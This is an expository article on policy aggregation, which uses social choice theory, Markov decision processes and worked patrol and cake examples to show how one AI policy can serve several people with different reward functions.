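# Policy aggregation: choosing one AI policy for several people with different reward functions

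## Markov decision processes and the problem of one policy for several people

Policy aggregation is the problem of choosing one way of behaving for an AI system that acts on behalf of several people who share an environment but want different things from the system. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, formulates the problem this way and approaches it through social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. The best-known part of that theory is voting rules, but a voting rule needs a list of candidates, and here the candidates are all the ways an AI could behave over an unlimited stretch of time.

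### The model

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a decision-maker whose choices affect the situations it will face later. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, work through the example of a reservoir with a dam at length. The *state* describes the present situation, here the level of the lake. The *actions* are the controller's options for how far to open the gates. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action; here, the weather makes the next level uncertain. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state, for instance the value of the electricity generated minus the damage from any flood. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not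 on how the lake reached its present level.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, such as opening the gates by a set amount at a given level, while a stochastic policy may split the probability among several actions.

Rewards arrive step after step, so comparing two policies requires boiling a whole stream of rewards down to one number. There are two usual ways to do it. One takes the long-run average reward per step. The other discounts: it multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward today. Either number, averaged over the chance in the policy and in the environment, is the *expected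 return* of the policy $\pi$:

$$J^{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J^{\gamma}(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the discount weights add up to one, so both versions are on the same scale as the rewards.

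With a single reward function, expected return ranks all policies from worst to best, possibly with ties. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) restates a classical theorem that, in the discounted case, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. An AI that serves one reward function therefore never needs to choose its actions at random. This no longer holds when there are several reward functions.

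### Learning what one person wants

In this model, aligning an AI to one person takes two steps because people's reward functions are not written down. The first is to infer a reward function from evidence about what the person wants, and the second is to find a policy with a high expected return under it. The two dominant families of methods differ mainly in the evidence they use.

Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell pose it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. In the reservoir example, this means observing how an experienced engineer opens the gates and looking for a reward function under which her policy is optimal. Many reward functions meet this condition. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives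 the trivial example of a function that assigns the same reward to every action in every state, which makes every policy optimal, including hers. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot determine the function's scale.

For one person, this ambiguity is often harmless. The algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) may never recover the expert's reward function, but it still produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by that unknown function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains more generally that, to compute an optimal policy, it is enough to learn a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

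Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses comparisons, and its best-known application is to language models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual procedure. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then fits a *reward model*, a function $r$ that scores responses, so that the scores predict the choices. The common assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the annotator prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ with probability

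$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and if $y$ scores one point higher, it is preferred about 73% of the time. Further training then shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the terms of a Markov decision process, the prompt is the state and the response is the action.

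In practice, the comparisons come from many annotators, and the procedure fits one reward function to all of them. Halpern and colleagues note that this treats conflicting preferences as noisy measurements of a single ground truth. Policy aggregation instead assumes that people actually want different things.

### Several people, one environment

Suppose there are $n$ people. Alamdari and colleagues describe their situation by a list

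$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, R_1, \dots, R_n \rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is a finite set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ a finite set of actions and $\mathcal{P}$ the transition probabilities. All of these are common to everyone. What differs is the reward function: person $i$ has their own, $R_i$, which assigns a number to each state and action. (The discounted version adds a starting distribution over states and a discount factor, again common to all.) Each person then has their own expected return $J_i(\pi)$ from any policy $\pi$, and prefers $\pi$ to $\pi'$ exactly when $J_i(\pi) > J_i(\pi')$.

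An *aggregation rule* takes all of $M$ and returns a single policy, the *collective policy*, which the AI follows on behalf of everyone. The problem is to find a good rule.

Because the model has only one $\mathcal{P}$, two people in it cannot disagree about what an action will lead to. Alamdari and colleagues do allow reward functions to reflect subjective beliefs as well as values and priorities, so a dispute about the facts has to enter as a difference in rewards. A common discount factor also cannot represent both a person who cares mostly about this year and another who cares mostly about the next fifty. To isolate the question of what to do with the reward functions, Alamdari and colleagues assume that someone has already inferred them accurately, for example by inverse reinforcement learning. This separation is reasonable but not complete, since ambiguities in the inference step carry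 over into whatever the rule does next.

In a *multi-objective Markov decision process*, the reward is a list of numbers, one per objective. This model is older than its use for groups of people, and Roijers and colleagues survey a large literature on it. For the reservoir, the objectives might be power production, irrigation and flood prevention, and each policy earns a separate expected return on each. The model describes policy aggregation if each number in the list is the reward for a different person. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, similarly assign one objective to each stakeholder and require the AI's policy to reflect the interests of all of them. They also warn that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a handful of objectives, typically two to four, which is far fewer than the number of residents in a town.

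Treating the objectives as people changes none of the equations, but it does change who is entitled to make the trade-offs. In much of the multi-objective literature, there is a single user with a *utility function*, a rule for turning the list of returns into one overall score. She may be unable to write the rule down, but she is entitled to give up some of her own electricity for a lower risk of flooding. When each return belongs to a different person, a trade-off takes something from one person and gives it to another, and it is not obvious who should decide the overall score.

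The older literature did notice this. Roijers and colleagues remark that an exact scoring rule is especially hard to specify when the designer is a committee or a legislature whose members have different agendas. They suggest computing a set of promising policies and letting the users pick one. Hayes and colleagues similarly suggest finding good policies for the reservoir first, then having a local council or a government decide collectively. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open how to make the final choice. An aggregation rule is a proposal for how to make it.

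### Why not a policy for each person?

When people want different things, it is sometimes possible to give each of them what they want. Halpern and colleagues describe work that trains separate reward models for different segments of a population, and other work that adapts a language model to the individual user. Two users can ask a chatbot the same question and get different answers, and neither is worse off because of the answer the other received.

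In the reservoir example, by contrast, everyone shares one lake, and every opening of the gates changes its level for all of them. Farmers downstream want the operator to store water through the winter and spring and release it in the irrigation season. People on the shore want the level kept within a range that avoids floods. A farmer's policy and a shore-dweller's policy will usually call for different actions in the same state, but the gates can be in only one position at a time. Any way of choosing the AI's actions in a shared environment therefore amounts to a single policy.

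Taking turns, with the farmers' policy in force one month and the shore-dwellers' the next, does not avoid the need to choose a single policy. The schedule is itself a single policy, provided that policies may depend on the date as well as the state, and it has to be compared with the other candidates. Letting policies depend on the date also adds little. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) studies long-run averages in finite environments where every policy that depends only on the current state eventually circulates within one set of states. It shows that in these environments people can do at least as well with a policy of this kind as with any schedule.

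### A running example: one patrol, two sites

We can check such claims by hand in a small example. Each day an AI sends one security patrol to site A (action $a$), to site B (action $b$), or along a route that passes both (action $c$). Ann cares about site A and Bob about site B. A patrol that passes both sites spends less time at each, so Ann and Bob each value it at 0.6 of a full visit to their own site.

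| | $a$: site A | $b$: site B | $c$: route past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's reward | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bob's reward | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

The patrol example has only one state, so today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's situation. This drastically simplifies the problem but keeps the conflict between people. In the simulation that Alamdari and colleagues use, five warehouses go from normal to risky to an incident when nobody checks on them, and the AI can monitor at most one at a time.

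With one state, a policy is just three probabilities $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$ that add up to 1. The average and the discounted return coincide, and

$$J_{\text{Ann}} = p_a + 0.6\,p_c, \qquad J_{\text{Bob}} = p_b + 0.6\,p_c.$$

Ann's best policy is to always choose $a$, which gives her 1 and Bob 0. Bob's best policy is to always choose $b$. Always choosing $c$ gives each of them 0.6.

### Pareto optimality, and how little it settles

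*Pareto optimality* is the standard candidate for something Ann and Bob should agree on before they bargain. A policy $\pi'$ *dominates* a policy $\pi$ if $J_i(\pi') \geq J_i(\pi)$ for every person $i$ and $J_i(\pi') > J_i(\pi)$ for at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. A dominated policy is hard to defend, since replacing it with one that dominates it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Alamdari and colleagues show how to make each of the rules they study Pareto optimal. If a single policy is optimal for everyone, a Pareto optimal rule will return such a policy.

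In the patrol example, the condition rules out the natural compromise of taking turns, with the patrol at A one day and at B the next. Taking turns gives Ann and Bob 0.5 each in the long run. It is dominated by always taking the long route, which gives each of them 0.6.

The argument extends to every policy that uses both $a$ and $b$. Suppose we move a small probability $\varepsilon$ from each of these actions to $c$, so that $c$ gains $2\varepsilon$ in total. Ann loses $\varepsilon$ from the visits to A and gains $0.6 \times 2\varepsilon = 1.2\varepsilon$ from the extra trips along the long route, a net gain of $0.2\varepsilon$. Bob's net gain is the same. So for any policy that sometimes sends the patrol to A alone and sometimes to B alone, another policy is better for both of them.

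What survives? Only the policies that mix $a$ with $c$, or $b$ with $c$, along with the three pure choices.

| Policy | Ann's return | Bob's return | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a$ | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Half $a$, half $c$ | 0.8 | 0.3 | yes |
| Always $c$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | yes |
| Half $b$, half $c$ | 0.3 | 0.8 | yes |
| Always $b$ | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Half $a$, half $b$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| One third each | 0.53 | 0.53 | no |

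No policy dominates a mixture of $a$ and $c$. The weighted sum $0.6\,J_{\text{Ann}} + 0.4\,J_{\text{Bob}}$ equals 0.6 under always $a$, 0.6 under always $c$ and 0.4 under always $b$, so its maximum over all policies is 0.6, and every mixture of $a$ and $c$ attains it. A dominating policy would have to exceed this maximum. The same argument with the two weights swapped covers mixtures of $b$ and $c$.

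The table lists five surviving policies, but there are infinitely many, because the AI can mix $a$ with $c$, or $b$ with $c$, in any ratio. These mixtures are the reason to allow stochastic policies. No deterministic policy gives Ann 0.8 and Bob 0.3, and an AI limited to deterministic policies could produce only three outcomes.

Hayes and colleagues observe that the *Pareto front*, the set of all Pareto optimal policies, often contains infinitely many policies when policies can be stochastic. Luo and Pappas work out the shape of the front when returns are long-run averages. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are the different people's returns, the points fill a convex body with flat faces. Each corner corresponds to some deterministic policy, and the Pareto front lies on the surface. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) reaches the same conclusion.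 In the patrol example, the body is a triangle with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), and the front consists of the two sides that meet at (0.6, 0.6).

The third side of the triangle runs from Ann's favourite policy to Bob's, and the points along it are the lotteries between the two. Both ends are Pareto optimal, but every point strictly between them is dominated. The patrol satisfies Luo and Pappas's assumptions, so this side is a counterexample to their general claim that the edge joining two adjacent Pareto optimal corners lies on the front. The mistake matters because a lottery between everyone's favourite policies can leave them all worse off than a policy that was nobody's first choice, even though it seems like a fair way to share one AI.

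How many policies Pareto optimality excludes depends on whether the environment offers compromises like the long route. Without action $c$, Ann's and Bob's returns always add up to 1. One can then gain only what the other loses, so every policy is Pareto optimal, including the lottery that was not when $c$ was available. Alamdari and colleagues use a larger version of this case in one of their proofs. It has a single state, any number of actions, and one person for each action, who is rewarded only by that action. The returns again always add up to 1, so Pareto optimality excludes no policy.

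Adding people to the group does not generally shrink the set of Pareto optimal policies either. Suppose a policy is Pareto optimal for a group, and a newcomer joins. Another policy can dominate it for the larger group only if it is better for the newcomer and exactly as good for every existing member, since it cannot be better for any of them without being worse for another. Barring such ties, every Pareto optimal policy remains so, and others may become Pareto optimal too. As the population grows larger and more varied, we should expect Pareto optimality to exclude fewer and fewer policies.

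Pareto optimality also does not require fairness. Always sending the patrol to site A is Pareto optimal, even though it gives Bob his lowest possible return. A rule that picked one person and optimised for them, breaking ties in favour of the others, would choose a Pareto optimal policy in every environment.

Removing the dominated policies therefore doesn't settle the disagreement between Ann and Bob. Moving from always $a$ to always $c$ lowers Ann's return by 0.4 and raises Bob's by 0.6. This is a good trade if a unit of Ann's reward is worth the same as a unit of Bob's. But their reward functions were inferred separately, and neither inference determined the scale.

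## How the problem differs from alignment to a single reward

Even if Ann's and Bob's rewards were on a common scale, the AI would face questions that don't arise when it serves Ann alone, starting with how to interpret her disagreement with Bob.

### Conflict or error

People may supply different reward functions because they want different things, or because they want the same thing and make mistakes about it. For example, if jurors disagree about whether the defendant was at the scene, some of them are wrong about a fact, whereas a family can disagree about where to go on holiday without anyone being wrong.

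Alamdari and colleagues contrast their work with an earlier model by Noothigattu and colleagues, in which each person's reward function is a noisy copy of one true reward function and the aim is to find a policy that is optimal for the true one. Alamdari and colleagues assume no true reward function, so the collective policy has to take both Ann's and Bob's reward functions into account.

The choice between these assumptions can determine what the AI does. Suppose it asks five people about the security patrol, and three give Ann's reward function while two give Bob's. First assume that the disagreement is due to error. Exactly one of the two functions is true, both are initially equally likely, and each person reports the true one with probability 0.6. Each extra vote for Ann's function then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Her function has one extra vote, so it is true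 with probability 0.6. Always visiting site A has an expected true return of 0.6, the same as always taking the long route.

Now suppose the AI asks a hundred people, and sixty give Ann's function while forty give Bob's. Ann's function leads by twenty votes, so the odds in its favor are $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1. The AI should send the patrol to site A every day and ignore site B.

If people disagree because they want different things, this conclusion is badly wrong. In both groups, 40% of people want site B visited, and asking more people has only made it clearer that this minority exists. More data can average out errors, but it gives no reason to stop serving a minority.

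The choice of whom to query also matters for different reasons under the two readings. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) presents an algorithm that chooses which of several teachers to query next. It assumes that each teacher picks an option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, where $v$ is the option's value and $\beta$, which the algorithm is given, measures how rational the teacher is. A teacher with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random, and $\beta = 1$ gives the Bradley–Terry model. A teacher with $\beta = 3$ picks the better of two options 95% of the time if their values differ by one point. If teachers differ only in how rational they are, the choice of whom to query affects how efficiently the algorithm learns their shared reward function, but if they want different things, anyone the AI never queries has no say in the policy.

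Real disagreements often involve both competing claims and unequal knowledge. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss annotators who judge whether a text is harmful. If most annotators don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a majority vote will train the AI to let it through. One remedy is to give more weight to the people whom the harm affects most. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that these people may have a stronger claim, or they may know more about the harm. A designer can adopt the same weights for either reason, and the difference will show only later, if the people with the extra weight turn out to be mistaken.

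The opposite objection to policy aggregation is that it treats errors as interests. If Bob cares about site B only because he wrongly thinks the valuable stock is there, an aggregation rule will treat his mistake like a real need. The remedy is to tell Bob where the stock is before inferring his reward function, because the mistake can't be detected from the function alone.

### Why a fair policy may have to randomise

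An AI that serves only Ann never needs to toss a coin, since one of her optimal policies is deterministic. But it may need to if its goal is to make the lower of Ann's and Bob's returns as high as possible. If the long route is removed from the patrol example, only two deterministic policies remain, and each gives either Ann or Bob a return of 0. Choosing by a fair coin toss each day gives both of them 0.5.

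The AI could instead alternate between the sites, which also gives each person 0.5 over the long run, without randomness. With discounting, however, the first turn is worth more. At $\gamma = 0.9$, strict alternation gives 0.526 to whoever goes first and 0.474 to the other. Alternation is impossible if the decision comes only once. A fair policy needs either memory or randomness so that it can act differently in the same state on different occasions. A policy that depends only on the current state has no memory, so it must randomize.

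Randomising is not always necessary. The long route is worth 0.6 to each person, so the deterministic policy of always taking it is best for the worse-off person. If the long route were worth only 0.4 to each of them, the coin toss would be better. A compromise beats the coin toss when it is worth more than half of what each person could get alone.

Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, examine how much randomising helps in a simpler setting of one-off yes-or-no decisions about many people, such as loan applications. The lender has its own utility, and a social planner scores each lending policy by how it affects different social groups. If the planner wants to reduce inequality between groups, randomised policies improve the available trade-offs when the lender's gain from a good loan is much larger than its loss from a bad one. If the planner wants to help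 the worst-off group instead, the lender's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group.

In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the benefit of randomising also depended on what the planner cared about. They measured the range of trade-offs that a class of policies offers, as a share of the largest conceivable range. On held-out data from the lender Home Credit, with one rule for all applicants, randomising raised this share from 0.01 to 0.30 when the planner cared about inequality, but left it at 0.85 when the planner cared about the worst-off group.

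The worst-off criterion requires randomising in the patrol example but hardly ever in lending. This is probably because a lender decides about thousands of applicants, so even a deterministic rule can approve some from each group. The patrol example has a single state, so a deterministic policy always takes the same action. Randomisation should therefore matter most in small environments, or where a few states account for most of the conflict.

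### Planning one step at a time

A standard way to find an optimal policy for one person is to break the problem into steps. Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected discounted sum of rewards that she can get from state $s$ onwards. The *Bellman equation* expresses it through the values of the states that may come next:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{P}(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

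Given the value of every possible next state, the AI can choose its current action without considering the rest of the plan. This works because the best way to continue from a state does not depend on what the AI would have done in states it never reached.

Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this still works for several people when the goal is to maximise the sum of their returns. The problem is then the same as serving one person whose reward is the sum of theirs. This equivalence relies on the goal being linear in the individual returns. Two common measures of fairness, the lowest return and the sum of the returns' logarithms, are not linear.

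Suppose chance leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and the AI makes one choice in each. In X, it can give Ann a reward of 1 and Bob 0, or give each 0.4. In Y, it can give Ann 0 and Bob 1, or give each 0.4. A deterministic plan fixes one choice for each state in advance, so there are four possible plans.

| Choice in X (Ann, Bob) | Choice in Y (Ann, Bob) | Ann's expected return | Bob's expected return | Lower of the two |
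|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The best plan for the worse-off person favours Ann in X and Bob in Y, and gives each of them an expected return of 0.5. Randomising cannot improve on this, since no plan makes the two expected returns add up to more than 1.

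If the AI instead maximises the lower of Ann's and Bob's returns separately in each state, it chooses the compromise in X, because the lower return is then 0.4 rather than 0. It does the same in Y, so Ann and Bob each get 0.4. Both expect less than they would under the best plan, so this is not a trade-off between efficiency and fairness. Planning step by step for a fair objective has produced a policy that is not Pareto optimal.

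Favouring Ann in X is fair only because the AI would have favoured Bob in Y. Judged from X alone, the plan looks very unfair to Bob. To follow the best plan, the AI must therefore keep a commitment that it would not make if it started from X. With a single reward function, the AI can safely replan along the way, because an optimal plan remains optimal from every state the AI reaches by following it.

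Ju and colleagues avoid the Bellman equation by choosing the whole plan at once. Their unknown is the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each pair of a state and an action. Write $d(s,a)$ for this frequency. In Alamdari and colleagues' notation, person $i$'s expected return is then

$$J_i = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,R_i(s,a),$$

which is linear in $d$. The condition that $d$ must come from an actual policy is also linear. In the X–Y case, it says that the frequencies of the two choices in X add up to one half, and likewise in Y. Making the lowest $J_i$ as high as possible under such conditions is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves efficiently. The policy follows by division: the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is $d(s,a)$ divided by the total frequency of $s$.

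The drawback is that the optimisation has at least one unknown for every pair of a state and an action, which is manageable for a dam with a hundred water levels but infeasible for a robot with a camera. For large problems, Ju and colleagues instead adjust a policy's parameters step by step in the direction that improves the fair objective.

### Fair in expectation, fair in the event

The winning plan in the X–Y case is uncomfortable because, although Ann and Bob each expect 0.5, it always leaves one of them with 1 and the other with 0. The compromise guarantees each of them 0.4.

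These are two different standards of fairness. We can take each person's expected return first and then look at the lower one, or we can look at the lower return in each run and then average over runs:

$$\min_i \mathbb{E}[G_i] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_i G_i\big],$$

where $G_i$ is what person $i$ actually receives. By the first formula, which measures fairness in expectation, the plan that favours Ann in X and Bob in Y scores 0.5 and the compromise 0.4. By the second, which measures fairness in the realised run, the plan scores 0 and the compromise still scores 0.4. So the AI that chose afresh in each state did nothing wrong by the standard of the realised run. It failed only at fairness in expectation.

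There is a strong argument for fairness in expectation. Before chance decides between X and Y, Ann and Bob would both vote for the plan that gives each of them 0.5 in expectation, and it seems perverse to deny them that plan in order to be fair to them. But if the state turns out to be X, Bob gets nothing, and it may not console him that he would have won in Y. His complaint is stronger if the stakes are high or if he never really agreed to the gamble.

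How far the standards diverge depends on how often the random draw is repeated. If the X–Y situation recurs every day for a thousand days, the plan gives Ann an average of 0.5 per day with a standard deviation of only about 0.016, and Bob gets the rest. The plan therefore beats the compromise for both of them in practically every run. If the branch happens only once and cannot be undone, no later draws can offset the first. Discounting has a similar effect because the first few draws carry most of the weight.

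When rewards build up over time, making the realised run fair can require the AI to remember who has already received what. Suppose the patrol visits only one site per day, for two days, and Ann's site came up on the first. To even things out, the AI must visit Bob's site on the second day, so its choice depends on the first day's visit. Alamdari and colleagues cite separate work, which Alamdari co-wrote, where fairness depends on the history of actions in this way. Their own formulation instead uses expected returns, so a person is indifferent between any two policies with the same expected return, no matter how widely the actual outcomes vary. Ju and colleagues also define fairness on expected returns.

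### People who discount differently

So far, Ann and Bob have discounted later rewards at the same rate. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that different rates cause problems even when the AI simply adds their returns together, without considering fairness.

His example is a daily choice between work and play. One reward function gives 0.5 for each day of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. The other gives 0.3 for each day of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. Pitis presents them as two sides of a procrastinator, but they could just as well belong to two people who share an AI. Adding up the discounted rewards gives these totals:

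| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the AI faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it again prefers to play one more day. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

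Pitis proves that the problem extends beyond this example. When people may have different discount factors, no method of forming a group preference can meet all four of the following conditions. First, the group preference must obey the usual axioms of expected utility. Second, it must be *dynamically consistent*, meaning that today's ranking of plans for tomorrow agrees with tomorrow's ranking. Third, if everyone is indifferent between two plans, the group must be too. Fourth, the method must work for any combination of individual preferences and give each person some influence.

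The core of the argument takes a few lines. By a theorem of Harsanyi's, the conditions on expected utility and indifference force the group's value for a plan to be a weighted sum of the individual values, $w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$, with fixed weights (leaving aside a constant). Let $V_1'$ and $V_2'$ be the two people's values, as of tomorrow, for everything from tomorrow onwards. Today they discount these to $\gamma_1V_1'$ and $\gamma_2V_2'$, so the group's value today for the same stretch of the plan is

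$$w_1\gamma_1V_1' + w_2\gamma_2V_2'.$$

Dynamic consistency requires $w_1\gamma_1V_1' + w_2\gamma_2V_2'$ to equal tomorrow's group value, $w_1V_1' + w_2V_2'$, times a single discount factor $\gamma$ for the group. This can hold for all plans only if $w_1\gamma_1 = w_1\gamma$ and $w_2\gamma_2 = w_2\gamma$. Since neither weight is zero, $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2$, which contradicts the assumption that the discount factors differ.

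Letting the weights change over time solves this problem. If tomorrow's weights are proportional to $w_1\gamma_1$ and $w_2\gamma_2$, today's and tomorrow's rankings agree. In the example, play and work both have a weight of 1 today, and tomorrow their weights are 0.5 and 0.9. Under tomorrow's weights, playing for one more day and then working is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 3 = 2.68$, while working straight away is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$, so the AI starts working.

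The reward for playing now depends on what happened before, not just on the present state and action. Pitis calls such rewards non-Markovian. In practice, the AI needs to store only one extra number per person, the factor by which that person's weight has changed so far.

This solution is consistent but may be unfair to the impatient person. The patient person's weight grows by a factor of 1.8 relative to his every day, so after ten days it is about 357 times as large. On the first day he has little reason to object because he hardly cares about day eleven, but when that day arrives he cares a great deal and has almost no say. Pitis acknowledges this problem, noting that dynamic consistency in effect lets the first day's preferences determine all later ones. He proposes partly reversing the change in weights at each step. In a variant where people gradually come to value occasional play,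 one such setting has the AI play once, work for 14 steps and then play every tenth step. Judged by the first day's preferences, this plan is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 for the plan that never returns to play.

### People who predict differently

Differences in belief also make the weights change, and the argument for this assumes only Pareto optimality. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties who build an AI together but disagree about how the world works. Each knows what the other believes, and neither wants to change their mind.

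He illustrates the result with a cake that a robot can give to Alice, give to Bob or cut in half. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. They disagree about a trivial fact, the tint of the cake in the robot's camera image. Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to Bob if it sees green. Alice and Bob each expect a value of $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, compared with 20 from half a cake. Both therefore prefer to bet on the colour, although one of them will get no cake.

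Critch derives the general rule from the same idea. Let $o$ be everything that the AI has observed so far and $a$ everything that it has done. A policy is Pareto optimal, by the parties' own beliefs, if for some starting weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ it chooses each further action to maximise

$$w_1\,\mathbb{P}_1(o \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1 \mid o,a] \;+\; w_2\,\mathbb{P}_2(o \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2 \mid o,a].$$

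Here $U_1$ is what party 1 wants to maximise, and $\mathbb{P}_1$ and $\mathbb{E}_1$ are probabilities and expectations under party 1's beliefs. The AI uses each party's beliefs to judge what is good for that party. It also multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party assigned to what the AI actually observed, so parties that predict better gain influence over what the AI does.

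In the cake example, suppose the weights start equal. When the robot sees red, they become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Giving her the whole cake then scores $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, cutting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the weights stayed equal, the robot would always cut the cake. Critch proves that, for any fixed weights, at least one of the two expects less than under the bet. If the parties share the same beliefs, they assign the same probability to every observation, so the ratio of the weights never changes and the method reduces to the ordinary weighted sum.

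The result is correct, but it is doubtful that an AI should act on it. Alice and Bob together expect 54 from a cake that yields at most 40. They both favor the bet only because their beliefs about the tint conflict. If the tint is actually equally likely to be red or green, the bet is worth 15 to each of them, and both would do better with half a cake. Pitis raises a similar objection to a closely related proposal by Desai and colleagues. He argues that when the AI is better informed than the people it serves, this kind of bargain leaves them worse off than they could be, so it would be better to reconcile their probabilities first. Critch would presumably reply that people whose probabilities can't be reconciled still have to agree on a machine, and that it would be hard to get them to accept a policy they both consider inferior.

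### What a shared environment rules out

Alamdari and colleagues avoid both complications by assumption. In their formulation, everyone shares the transition probabilities $\mathcal{P}$, so nobody gains influence by predicting well. Everyone also shares the discount factor, or has none when returns are long-run averages, so Pitis's impossibility result does not apply.

In the cake example, the reward functions can absorb these differences, since they may reflect subjective beliefs. If the model gives red and green a probability of one half each, we multiply Alice's rewards by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ when the tint is red and by $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ when it is green. A whole cake on red is then worth 54 to her, so its expected value under the model's probabilities is 27, the same as under her own beliefs.

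Over a longer run the trick fails, because the multiplier becomes a product over every observation so far, and a reward function of the present state and action cannot depend on the past. Individual discount factors cause the same difficulty. To give a person her own factor $\gamma_i$ in a model with a common $\gamma$, we would multiply her rewards at step $t$ by $(\gamma_i/\gamma)^t$, which depends on $t$. We could add the step number or each person's record of predictions to the state, but over an unlimited time these take infinitely many values, and the model allows only finitely many states.

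Assuming shared probabilities and a shared discount factor is useful because each policy then has one occupancy measure, a list of frequencies that everyone evaluates with their own rewards. If Ann and Bob predicted differently, the same policy would correspond to a different list for each of them, and it would no longer be clear what it means to compare policies by the share of all policies that each person likes less. The simplification probably leaves out little in a dispute between neighbours about patrol routes. But in a dispute about climate policy, people differ above all in what they predict and in how much they care about the distant future, so the formulation would leave out most of what they are arguing about.

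### Are reward functions the right thing to aggregate?

All of this assumes that each person has a reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this assumption. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that a reward function captures only the resulting preferences.

Some of what people want does not fit into a reward function. For example, whether an action keeps a promise depends on what someone said earlier, and a reward that depends only on the present state cannot capture this unless the designer records promises in the state. Values that resist comparison are harder to accommodate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who must choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a rich one without political freedom. She may prefer neither without regarding them as equally good. If she did regard them as equally good, a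 slightly higher salary in one would settle the choice, but it may well not. A reward function has to rank one option above the other or score them equally, and either would misrepresent her preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that the preferences people report may not be what should count. Most users might say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, but that would not show that the model should write them, and a veto for the copyright holders might be more appropriate. People also adapt their preferences to bad circumstances, so those who have learned to expect little may ask for little. Instead of aggregating preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate norms for each role that an AI plays, which the AI would follow much as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. They expect people to agree on such norms more easily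 than on a single ranking of all outcomes.

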